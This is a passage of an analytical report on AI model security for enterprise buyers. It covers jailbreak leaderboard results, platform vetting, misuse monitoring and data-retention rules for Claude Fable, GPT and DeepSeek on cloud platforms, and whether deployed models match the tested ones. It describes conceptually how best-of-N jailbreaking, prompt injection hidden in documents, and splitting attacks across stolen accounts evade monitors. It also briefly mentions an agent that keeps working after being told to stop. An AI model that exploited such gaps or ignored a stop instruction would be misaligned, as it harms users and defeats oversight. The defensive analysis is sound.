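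| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 specialist-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the specialist's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one area. The estimated costs differ by a factor of more than 200. These estimates are the least reliable part of the result because they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Other ways of calculating them changed the amounts but not the ranking. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound because the researchers had no successful attack from which to calculate a cost. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, based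 on the type of confidence interval that Timm and colleagues report for their counts.

Timm and colleagues tested the models under nearly identical conditions, calling each one directly through its API, with no product around it, and scoring the text it returned. They first screened Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. That probably put Claude and GPT at a disadvantage, because models that reason for longer are generally harder to jailbreak. Limits on answer length also varied, but this seems to have made almost no difference.

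An AI grader judged which attacks had worked. When members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 responses by hand, the grader agreed with them on 89%. It wrongly reported success in 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6% of those that were, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. The miss rate for Claude and GPT is unknown because the 200 labelled responses from those models contained no real jailbreaks. Those responses also came from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The ranking still looks secure, because the grader would have had to miss far more than a quarter of the successes to report none when there were hundreds.

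Timm and colleagues also note that they left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful, and that they checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The results also apply only to the versions tested. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks in biology that specialist-built attacks had exposed in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in every other area. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to general release on 1 July, after Anthropic dealt with a jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict it. The model was tested after that repair, in mid-July.

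The comparison has two gaps for the insurer. FAR.AI did not rank a DeepSeek model, although it used a jailbroken one to draft many of the harmful requests. It also gave the models no tools or tasks to carry out, so the results do not show which model would follow instructions hidden in white text in a plumber's estimate. Timm and colleagues argue that a model with weak safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have worked hardest, is probably weak elsewhere too. That is plausible, but strong safeguards in those areas do not show that a model is strong elsewhere, since it could refuse every request about explosives and still approve a doctored invoice.

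### Which safeguards follow the model

A vendor might choose Claude or GPT because of FAR.AI's results and then buy it through a cloud platform. Whether the vendor gets the same protection depends on where each safeguard operates. Refusal training is part of the model, so it carries over unless someone retrains the model. The developer's pre-release tests also remain relevant if the platform serves the same version.

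Filters and monitors are separate software that runs alongside the model. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, so the model's training may account for only some of Claude's and GPT's resistance. The company that serves the model has to run the other layers. In a post about Azure AI Foundry, as Foundry was then called, Microsoft stated that it hosted the platform's models entirely on its own servers, with no connection to their developers while the models ran. Under that arrangement, a developer cannot filter requests from its own servers, so Microsoft has to supply any filter. But Anthropic now operates Claude in Foundry, so it can run its own safeguards.

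Commitments in a safety framework mostly concern decisions a developer makes before anyone sells the model, such as which tests to run and whether the results permit a release, so they affect the model however it is sold. But they are promises to the public, and the vendor's contract with Amazon gives the vendor no obvious way to enforce them.

Other commitments apply only to a developer's own products. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with publishing its system prompts, but the claims assistant runs on instructions that the software company wrote, so Anthropic's prompts reveal little about it. A developer's published policy on keeping or deleting data may also be irrelevant when a cloud platform holds the data. The vendor should ask whether each safeguard that influenced its choice operates on the route it is buying. A system card or an index grade may not contain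 the answer.

### What a platform checks before listing a model

Microsoft has published enough about its checks to follow them step by step. The first is a security scan, which Microsoft performs on its "highest-visibility" models before release. It has four parts:

- a search for malicious code inside the model's files
- a search for known and previously unknown software vulnerabilities
- a search for backdoors, such as hidden code that runs commands or contacts other computers
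- an inspection of the model's layers and components for tampering or corruption

The model card shows whether Microsoft has scanned a model. These checks look for ways the model's files could attack the computer they run on, which is a real risk with files from unfamiliar sources. A model that passes all four can still follow instructions hidden in a document, because that weakness is not a defect in its files. Microsoft warns that no scan can detect every malicious action and advises customers to decide whether to trust a model based mainly on their view of its developer.

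Microsoft gave DeepSeek R1 a second, more intensive review because the model was attracting so much attention. Microsoft's experts examined its source code, and its red teams, specialists who attack a system to find weaknesses, probed the model before release. Microsoft's post does not include the teams' findings, and the model card at the time had no label for this higher level of checking. A customer could learn that the review had taken place but could not use it to compare R1 with another model.

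The third check, on behaviour, is the Responsible AI review of the models Microsoft sells directly. In an April 2026 copy of its transparency note on Foundry's safety evaluations, Microsoft states that all other models "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and names Anthropic's as an example. This is blunter than the catalogue's general description of partner models.

Microsoft's experts examined a model from DeepSeek in detail, which has a failing grade in the safety index, while models from Anthropic, which has the highest grade, entered the same catalogue without an evaluation by Microsoft. This may still be a sensible use of limited staff, since the platform's own testing adds most where the developer has published least. But a Foundry customer who assumes that Microsoft has tested Claude is mistaken, and Microsoft tells customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations even on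 the models it has reviewed. The note applies to Foundry, so it does not show what testing Microsoft did before it put Claude into Copilot, its own product.

The terms for Claude on Bedrock and Google Cloud contain no comparable account of what Amazon or Google checks, though Amazon has tested at least one partner's model, Claude Fable 5. Google's grades and Amazon's transparency score in the indices concern the models those companies train, so a buyer cannot infer from them how carefully either company vets other developers' models. The software company would need to ask Amazon which of its three models Amazon has tested, for what, and with which filters switched on.

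### Microsoft's safety leaderboard

Microsoft also publishes a ranking that lets customers compare models on safety as well as quality, cost and speed. Microsoft launched it on 20 June 2025 (Liu, 2025, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*) and still labelled it a preview in April 2026. A chart plots safety against quality, so customers can look for the most capable model above a chosen level of safety.

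The main ranking uses HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. Microsoft sends the requests to each model and calculates the attack success rate:

```
attack success rate = harmful completions / attempts
```

A model that fulfils 6 of 300 harmful requests has a rate of 2%, and a lower rate is better. Microsoft publishes separate rankings for two more benchmarks, whose scores mean different things.

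| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Respond to plainly worded harmful requests | Attack success rate; lower is safer | Whether the model refuses a disguised request, or an instruction hidden in a document |
| ToxiGen | Classify sentences about 13 minority groups as toxic or benign | F1 score, which combines how many toxic sentences the model catches with how many of its accusations are right; higher is better | Whether the model writes toxic text itself |
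| WMDP | Answer questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Accuracy; higher means more hazardous knowledge | Whether the model would share that knowledge with an attacker |

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the easiest of the three to misread. A model that knows a lot of biology but reliably refuses to help with weapons scores worse than one that knows little and tries to help anyone, so capable models will tend to do badly on it. The benchmark is useful for deciding which models need strong safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether they have them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI publication, argues that developers should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards, because raw capability and the strength of the safeguards are separate things to measure.

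Microsoft also varies the settings between benchmarks, running HarmBench and ToxiGen with Foundry's own filters off and WMDP with them on, although those filters do not target hazardous knowledge. Turning the filters off is reasonable for a comparison because it isolates the model. However, a customer who leaves the default filter on should see fewer harmful answers than the ranking implies, unless the customer's interface bypasses the filter.

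The biggest weakness of Microsoft's HarmBench ranking is that it uses only direct requests, with no attempt to get around a refusal. In *HELM Safety*, a 2024 Stanford comparison of models, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues gave nine models HarmBench's ordinary requests and then versions that an automated method had altered to defeat safeguards. Scores were 25.9% worse on average with the altered requests, but the drop ranged from about 10% to more than 55%, and the order of the models changed. Claude 3 Haiku fell from second place to fourth, and GPT-4 Turbo from third to sixth. A buyer who relied on the direct requests would have overestimated every model's safety and sometimes picked the less resistant of two models. The models tested are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the reason for testing under attack still applies.

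Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) criticises the ranking on this ground, and also for counting mild and severe violations the same, having no test for self-harm or insecure code, and giving no confidence intervals. Enkrypt AI sells safety testing and promotes its own leaderboard, so it has an interest in finding fault. Its complaint that weapons and criminal planning are missing is overstated, since HarmBench includes chemical and biological weapons and illegal activities. But its complaint about confidence intervals is easy to confirm. If one model fulfils 3 of 300 harmful requests and another fulfils 6, the second has twice the attack success rate, but the 95% intervals (roughly 0.3% to 2.9% and 0.9% to 4.3%) overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

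Another objection is that Microsoft is ranking products it sells. It had invested around $14 billion in OpenAI when it was preparing the ranking, according to Verdict's (2025) summary of a Financial Times report. It also sells OpenAI's models alongside those of OpenAI's competitors. Microsoft chooses the benchmarks, settings and models, and prioritises models it sells directly. A partner's model may therefore be missing from the ranking for reasons unrelated to its safety.

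However, HarmBench's requests and grading method are public, so a developer that suspected Microsoft of favouring OpenAI could repeat the test. Microsoft also earns money from the other models. There is no evidence here that it has tilted the results, and the choice of test seems a more serious problem than who runs it. A neutral body that used the same direct requests would miss the same failures. It would also face the problem, which Microsoft acknowledges, that public benchmarks become less useful as developers train models on similar material.

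Independent alternatives also have gaps. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has released an early version of a jailbreak test with a measure it calls the "Resilience Gap" (MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*). This measure could supply what Microsoft's ranking lacks, but the early version covers only single exchanges in English. MLCommons also anonymises the results, so a software company choosing between OpenAI and DeepSeek could not find out how either had done.

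## Who watches for misuse of a resold model

Testing before a sale can't reveal what customers will do with a model afterwards, so detecting misuse requires monitoring. A developer that sells its model directly receives the prompts and can monitor them for misuse itself. When a cloud platform resells the model, the developer may never receive the prompts, and many customers use a platform for that reason.

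### Why detection needs stored traffic

Filters that check each request as it arrives and store nothing are compatible with zero data retention, an arrangement under which no company stores prompts or outputs after the model has answered. They can catch someone who asks outright for a computer virus, but they do worse against someone who splits the work into innocent-looking pieces. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an OpenAI example in which a person asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Many honest engineers ask both questions, so neither one is evidence of misuse by itself.

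Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording one request, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model answers it. Stolen access keys are another difficult case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief's requests look ordinary one at a time, so a reviewer has to compare them with the company's normal traffic. The problem may also come from the model itself, for example when an agent keeps working after its user tells it to stop.

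Before June 2026, AWS did not store Bedrock prompts or outputs. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system. Classifiers labelled prompts and outputs by type of harm, and AWS looked for recurring behaviour in the labels. No person read the text. Developers could receive anonymised statistics from the classifiers but no content. AWS could therefore have noticed that an account triggered the same label every night, but it could not have read the earlier text to find out whether the account belonged to a criminal or to a company testing its own defences.

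According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Bedrock passed customers' procurement and legal reviews because it guaranteed that model developers never saw customer data.

### Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted customers. Anthropic classes both as Covered Models, which it considers capable enough to need extra retention, review and access rules wherever it sells them. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the two models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that this requirement overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep those agreements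 by staying on older Claude models.

Bedrock customers choose a data retention mode, which sets how much storage and sharing they allow. In June, Fable 5 accepted only `provider_data_share`, a mode that allowed AWS to pass prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS told customers in its launch post that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to customers but limited its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose the questions. The retention rule was meant to make the model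 safer to sell, but it also left buyers without an independent test of the model's abilities.

AWS withdrew both models on 12 June because of a US government directive. Fable 5 later returned on the same terms. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* reports that `provider_data_share` was still the only mode the model accepted on 5 July.

The terms changed with Fable 5.1, when AWS introduced a mode called `aws_review` on 1 September. In this mode, AWS keeps prompts and outputs inside its own boundary for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff do the human review. The next day, according to ConductAtlas, AWS removed a sentence about transferring customers' content to Anthropic from its service terms. By 23 November, AWS's *Data retention* applied `aws_review` to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and called the older mode "legacy". AWS now shares no content with developers,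 even if a customer's setting still permits it. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but no longer does the review itself on Bedrock.

Also on 1 September, Anthropic announced a third arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, under which a customer can store the monitoring data in its own Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

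More than 100 customers helped design the system. Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval is weak evidence that the system would suit a small software company.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated software that looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and can act on it without seeing the prompts. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal by sharing the relevant content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule. In an August risk report, quoted in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic acknowledged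 that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt one too.

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that a new Anthropic system now let enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the system as a public beta.

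In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, an option available on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. The option covers only a customer's internal applications, so the software company that sells the claims assistant to insurers would not qualify automatically. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows certain products to offer it to their own business customers, but only under terms agreed with Anthropic.

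### The criticism of the launch

Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, published a detailed attack on the June launch the next day. He argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutrality between customers and developers, and that without this neutrality it was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". He accepted that customers should be responsible for their settings, but complained that AWS had given security teams no time to prepare. The sharing mode went live with the models, before AWS had published instructions for blocking it across an organisation.

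AWS did leave sharing off by default, and Bedrock refused requests to Fable 5 until it was turned on. This prevents accidental sharing, but an engineer with a suitable access key could still turn sharing on to try the new model. InfoQ reports that AWS later published guidance on isolating Fable in a separate project. AWS also now documents two organisation-wide controls, one that blocks all retention and one that allows storage but blocks human review.

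Google's rules would have addressed part of this complaint. In its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google Cloud promises 30 days' notice before applying the extra monitoring terms to a feature that is already generally available. But a new model can have such terms from its first day, as Fable 5 did on Bedrock.

Farris also objected that a single call could change the setting for a whole account. The command in AWS's launch post did exactly that. By 16 June, however, AWS had documented a setting for individual projects, and the two settings combine as follows:

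```
effective mode = first setting other than "inherit", checking
                 project → account → model default

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share
```

A model is available only if the effective mode is at or above its minimum. If the software company sets its account to `none` and one project to `aws_review`, Fable works only in that project. AWS stores nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, which permits `none`, even in that project, because the setting only permits storage and the model determines whether AWS stores anything.

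The objection was therefore overstated for companies that use projects. It still holds for customers on `bedrock-runtime`, the older of Bedrock's two interfaces, which has no projects. The account setting also applies to one AWS region at a time, so forbidding retention in Virginia has no effect in Stockholm.

AWS's activity log also recorded changes made through the newer interface under a different source name, so a security team whose alerts covered only the established Bedrock names could have missed the switch to data sharing. Farris found that AWS's documentation did not list the account-wide change among logged events, and advised customers to check their own accounts.

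Farris argued that Anthropic became a subprocessor once it received the data, so customers would have to revise their contracts and privacy records. US law requires an agreement for handling health data, and one healthcare customer quoted by InfoQ had this agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. Moving the review to AWS removes most of this difficulty, because the data stays with a company the customer already has a contract with. Farris also worried that American authorities could demand the data from Anthropic, but this concern applies to AWS too, since it is also an American company.

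The change is less useful to customers who wanted nobody to read their prompts, because under `aws_review` AWS still keeps everything sent to Fable, and its staff may read some of it.

### The rules at the end of November 2026

Monitoring of the same model can now differ considerably depending on where a customer buys it. The table shows the standard rules, except in the row on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its sources are the AWS and Anthropic pages already named, AWS's updated *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and the monitoring rules of Google Cloud and OpenAI.

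| Model and route | Who stores prompts and outputs | How long | Who runs the classifiers | Which people may look | Who may suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, direct or on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, all traffic | At least 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if content is flagged | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS, all traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS, on the stored traffic | AWS staff | AWS; Anthropic's terms also allow suspension |
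| Claude Fable with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | Reported as 30 days | Anthropic operates the detection | The customer's staff | Anthropic keeps its enforcement powers |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only | Up to 30 days | AWS | Nobody; AWS provides for automated review only | AWS |
| DeepSeek on Bedrock | Nobody, for abuse detection | Not applicable | AWS may | Nobody | AWS |
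| Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna on Google Cloud | Google, all traffic | Up to 30 days | Google and the developer | Authorised Google staff | Google |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Google, suspicious prompts only | Up to 90 days | Google | Authorised Google staff | Google |
| OpenAI's models, direct | OpenAI, all traffic | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI staff, unless the customer has an arrangement that excludes them | OpenAI |

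Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention on several of the routes, usually with the developer's approval. Even under zero retention, staff at all these companies may examine suspected child sexual abuse material.

The rules for OpenAI's models on Bedrock seem poorly suited to OpenAI's own example of an attack split across two conversations. AWS stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, so if neither conversation looks suspicious by itself, AWS keeps neither and can't connect them later. On Google Cloud, all of the same person's requests to GPT Sol would be stored for up to 30 days.

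Google also applies different logging rules to its own models. For ordinary Gemini models, customers with a negotiated Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from prompt logging by default. For the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, Google may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but it stores the logs inside the customer's environment and does not let its staff read those of customers with a Master Agreement. For Claude Fable and the newer GPT models, the addendum allows human review and storage outside the customer's account. A customer who switches from Gemini to Claude on the same platform therefore accepts different monitoring and must consent to the addendum once for each project.

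OpenAI may also withdraw a model from zero data retention for particular customers, with written notice in advance. One replacement is storage that OpenAI's staff cannot read except where the law requires it. Another, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, lets staff read flagged content. A customer that has promised its own clients that nobody will store their data should allow for this.

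On Foundry, who reviews content for misuse depends on who operates the model. Microsoft's own staff analyse prompts and outputs for harmful content and patterns of misuse in the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, though managed customers can apply to change this. Anthropic operates Claude, and automated safeguards can refer content to Anthropic's reviewers even when the model runs on Azure, as InfoQ reported in July. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users of Fable 5 see a warning that the model's provider retains their prompts and responses, according to itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*.

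The companies' statements about Fable don't all agree, partly because some pages are older than the current arrangements.

| Question | Dated statements |
|---|---|
| Does data leave Bedrock for Anthropic? | AWS, 9 June: yes. Anthropic, 26 July: retained data "stays in AWS". AWS, 23 November: no |
| Does data leave Google Cloud for Anthropic? | Anthropic, 26 July: retained data "stays in GCP". Google, 23 November: customers must enable sharing Fable 5 data with Anthropic |
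| How long does the data last? | AWS and Google, 23 November: up to 30 days. Anthropic, 24 November: at least 30 days on every platform |
| What may AWS staff read? | AWS, 4 November: traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS, 23 November: AWS may review data "on any request" |

Farris suggested that both early statements about Bedrock could be true if the data stayed in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. The September change makes this less important for Bedrock, but the same explanation might apply to Google. Google's sentence about sharing mentions Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but no later versions, so it may also be left over from June. A customer with confidential data should get Google's answer in writing before relying on either company's account.

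The difference between "up to" and "at least" 30 days matters to a vendor that has promised customers that it will delete their data within a month. Anthropic automatically deletes most content after 30 days but makes an exception for safety investigations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* gives a limit of two years for flagged content.

### Choosing between the developer, the platform and the customer

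An attacker with stolen access keys from 40 companies could try to get one harmful request past a model's safeguards by sending ten variations of it through each company's account, 400 in all. Each company would see only ten odd requests in its own logs, but a reviewer who could compare all the accounts would have a good chance of recognising best-of-N jailbreaking.

A developer that holds the logs can make this comparison for its direct customers. It probably also knows the most about new attacks on its model and can use what it finds to improve its classifiers or training. However, the customers give up some confidentiality, and litigants may seek the stored logs. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, but OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept theirs.

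A platform can compare activity across accounts and across different developers' models. If the attacker used an OpenAI model to study a network and Claude to write the attack, AWS would be the only supplier that received both sets of prompts. But its record would be incomplete, because AWS keeps all of the Fable traffic, only the flagged OpenAI traffic and none of the DeepSeek traffic. A careful attacker could use the model with the least retained traffic for the most revealing steps. AWS also does not describe comparing different customers' stored prompts. Google's addendum allows Google to aggregate data, but only to ensure safe use "in relation to the Relevant Project", and it is unclear whether that permits a comparison between two customers.

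Anthropic may also learn less from attacks on its own model when AWS does the reviewing. In April AWS reserved the right to send developers anonymised classifier statistics, but its November page does not mention this. If AWS staff found a new jailbreak, Anthropic would need at least a description of it to protect customers elsewhere. AWS could send one without naming the customer or sharing the customer's documents, but its published rules do not require it to.

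The customer knows its own business best. A bank's security team can find out in a few minutes that alarming prompts came from testers the bank hired, and its staff may already have permission to read the documents involved. But the team also has to deal with every alert, and a small company may have nobody to do it. If the customer is itself the wrongdoer, an alert sent only to the customer is useless. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to run under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which reduces that danger. It doesn't remove it, because some attacks get past checks on single requests, which is why traffic was stored in the first place.

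Anthropic said it needed retention to connect activity across accounts. It has not said whether its new system can connect accounts that belong to different customers once each customer holds its own logs. If it can't, the attacker with 40 stolen keys has a better chance than under the June rule. OpenAI's design partly addresses this problem, because OpenAI could notice 40 customers producing the same category of alert on the same night. But OpenAI would not know that the prompts matched, and ten variations might be too few to set off an alert.

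Systems other than the customer's may also still read the logs after they move to the customer's cloud, because detection software has to process the text wherever it is. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that a mandatory copy still exists, and that a thief who got into the customer's cloud account could take it. Encryption and hardware that can prove what software it is running may limit what the developer learns. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the problems that remain with such designs.

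For a large bank, the best of these arrangements seems to be for the bank to review its own alerts while the developer receives their categories and severities, provided the developer compares them across customers. For a small vendor, review by the platform is probably safer than an alert queue that nobody reads. Neither judgement can be based on detection rates, because Anthropic's announcement reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but doesn't give figures for how many attacks the stored traffic exposed. The company also hasn't shown why 30 days is the right storage period.

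In the case of the claims assistant, AWS can see the software company's account but not which insurer or policyholder wrote a prompt. If AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the account, and it may suspend access if nobody replies. One policyholder's behaviour could therefore shut down the assistant for every insurer that uses it if the software company misses the email. The software company can prevent this by monitoring that address and recording which insurer and user sent each request, since no other company can match a suspicious prompt to a person.

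It also has to do its own monitoring for insurance fraud. The new monitoring systems focus on cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, so a plumber's estimate with hidden instructions would probably trigger none of them.

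## Whether the customer gets the model that was tested

Developers' published tests are useful to the software company only if the models behind its assistant behave like the ones the developers tested. Anthropic might test a version of Claude behind Anthropic's own filters, with no instructions from an insurer. The claims assistant might run a later version, also called Claude, behind a different filter and with system prompts from two other companies. Some of these differences make a product safer, but any of them can make the figures in a system card a poor guide to how the product behaves.

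### The filter around the model

Customers of Microsoft Foundry can bypass its default content filter or switch it off. They can switch it off separately for each endpoint (the address at which software reaches a model), at set-up or later. A company could therefore run its safety tests on an endpoint with the filter on and send its own customers to one with the filter off.

Customers can also run some of the catalogue's models on virtual machines reserved for them, but they then have to connect Microsoft's filtering service themselves and pay for it separately. As a result, two companies that use the same weights can have quite different protection.

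The filter doesn't replace the developer's safeguards, even when it is on. The harmful content it checks for doesn't include an instruction to approve a plumber's estimate. Microsoft's filtering service can also check for jailbreaks, but the default filter doesn't.

A missing filter is hard to notice in normal use because a filter has no visible effect on harmless requests. The software company can check that the filter is on by sending the live endpoint a few requests that the filter should block, and repeating the test whenever someone changes the settings.

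### System prompts from several companies

A new system prompt can change a product's behaviour even if the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with altered system prompts. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

OpenAI's published rules rank OpenAI's instructions to its models first, then those of the company that built the application, then the user's. This ranking is little help when the software company's instructions conflict with the insurer's, because both probably fall in the middle rank.

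*Position is Power* tested a related question, which is whether it matters if a fact about the user comes from the system prompt or from the user. The researchers took six models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one condition the system prompt told the model that it was talking to, for example, a Christian or a union leader. In another the user said so. Each model then wrote 200 words about each of 50 demographic groups, and a separate language model scored the texts for negative sentiment. The measure of bias was how much the description of a group varied with the audience:

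```
bias(group) = highest negative score across audiences
            − lowest negative score across audiences
```

Averaged over the groups, bias was higher with the system prompt in five of the six models. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. It was smaller in each developer's cheaper model, and almost zero (−0.003) in GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help to maintain economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described centrists neutrally when the user gave the same information.

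In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as allocating an organ for transplant. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the no-identity baseline than stating it in the user's message did. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message identified the user as Black.

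Some of the difference may come from an extra instruction rather than from where the identity was stated. The system prompt that named the audience also told the model to answer in keeping with that identity, while the user's message only stated it. The models are also now old, and the study used only one system prompt at a time, so it doesn't measure what happens when several companies stack their prompts. It still gives the software company a reason to be careful about putting a policyholder's age or nationality into a system prompt. It is also a reason to test the assistant with the insurer's instructions in place.

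### New versions and compressed weights

Customers can turn on automatic updates for some models in Microsoft's catalogue, so that a product moves to a newer version as older ones are retired. This saves work, but the version that answers policyholders in June may not be the one the software company tested in March. A contract can require version pinning, which prevents a switch until the customer agrees.

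A pinned version can still run on different hardware or software, or with compressed weights. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that compression barely changed scores on most standard benchmarks. On a large test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% before compression and 77.8% when compressed to 8 bits. But that test doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a platform can't infer from these scores that the compressed model still refuses them as reliably.

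Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes by sending the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested one token (a word or part of a word) and its log probabilities, which indicate how likely the model was to produce each candidate token. These numbers fluctuate even without a change, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and counted only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. Two were on the four Azure endpoints and none were on OpenAI's 19, but four endpoints are too few for a comparison.

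The method can't distinguish a new model from new graphics chips, and no provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but the method works only where an endpoint returns log probabilities. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, neither Amazon Bedrock nor Anthropic returned them.

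*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from the first word of its responses. The researchers searched for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words, because a tiny change in the weights then makes one word much more likely than the other. If a prompt used to produce both words and now produces only one, something has probably changed. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected users of a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method failed on two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Bedrock, because Bedrock hid the models' reasoning and the researchers could not see the first word.

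Changes can also be accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, yet went undetected for weeks.

### Routers and combined models

A product that uses a model router may answer consecutive questions with different models. Routers usually save money by sending easy requests to a cheaper model, and some also switch models when one fails. Copilot's Researcher instead uses one model to draft and another to review.

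Separate safety tests on each model don't add up to a test of such a product. Suppose a router sends 10% of requests to a model that fulfils 20% of harmful requests, and the rest to a model that fulfils 1%. If it treats harmful requests like any others, the product's attack success rate is

```
0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%
```

But if the router sends short requests to the cheaper, weaker model, an attacker who keeps requests short could succeed nearly 20% of the time. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who sends the same request 20 times has an 88% chance of reaching the weaker model at least once. A router that shortens a model's reasoning to save money may also make it easier to jailbreak.

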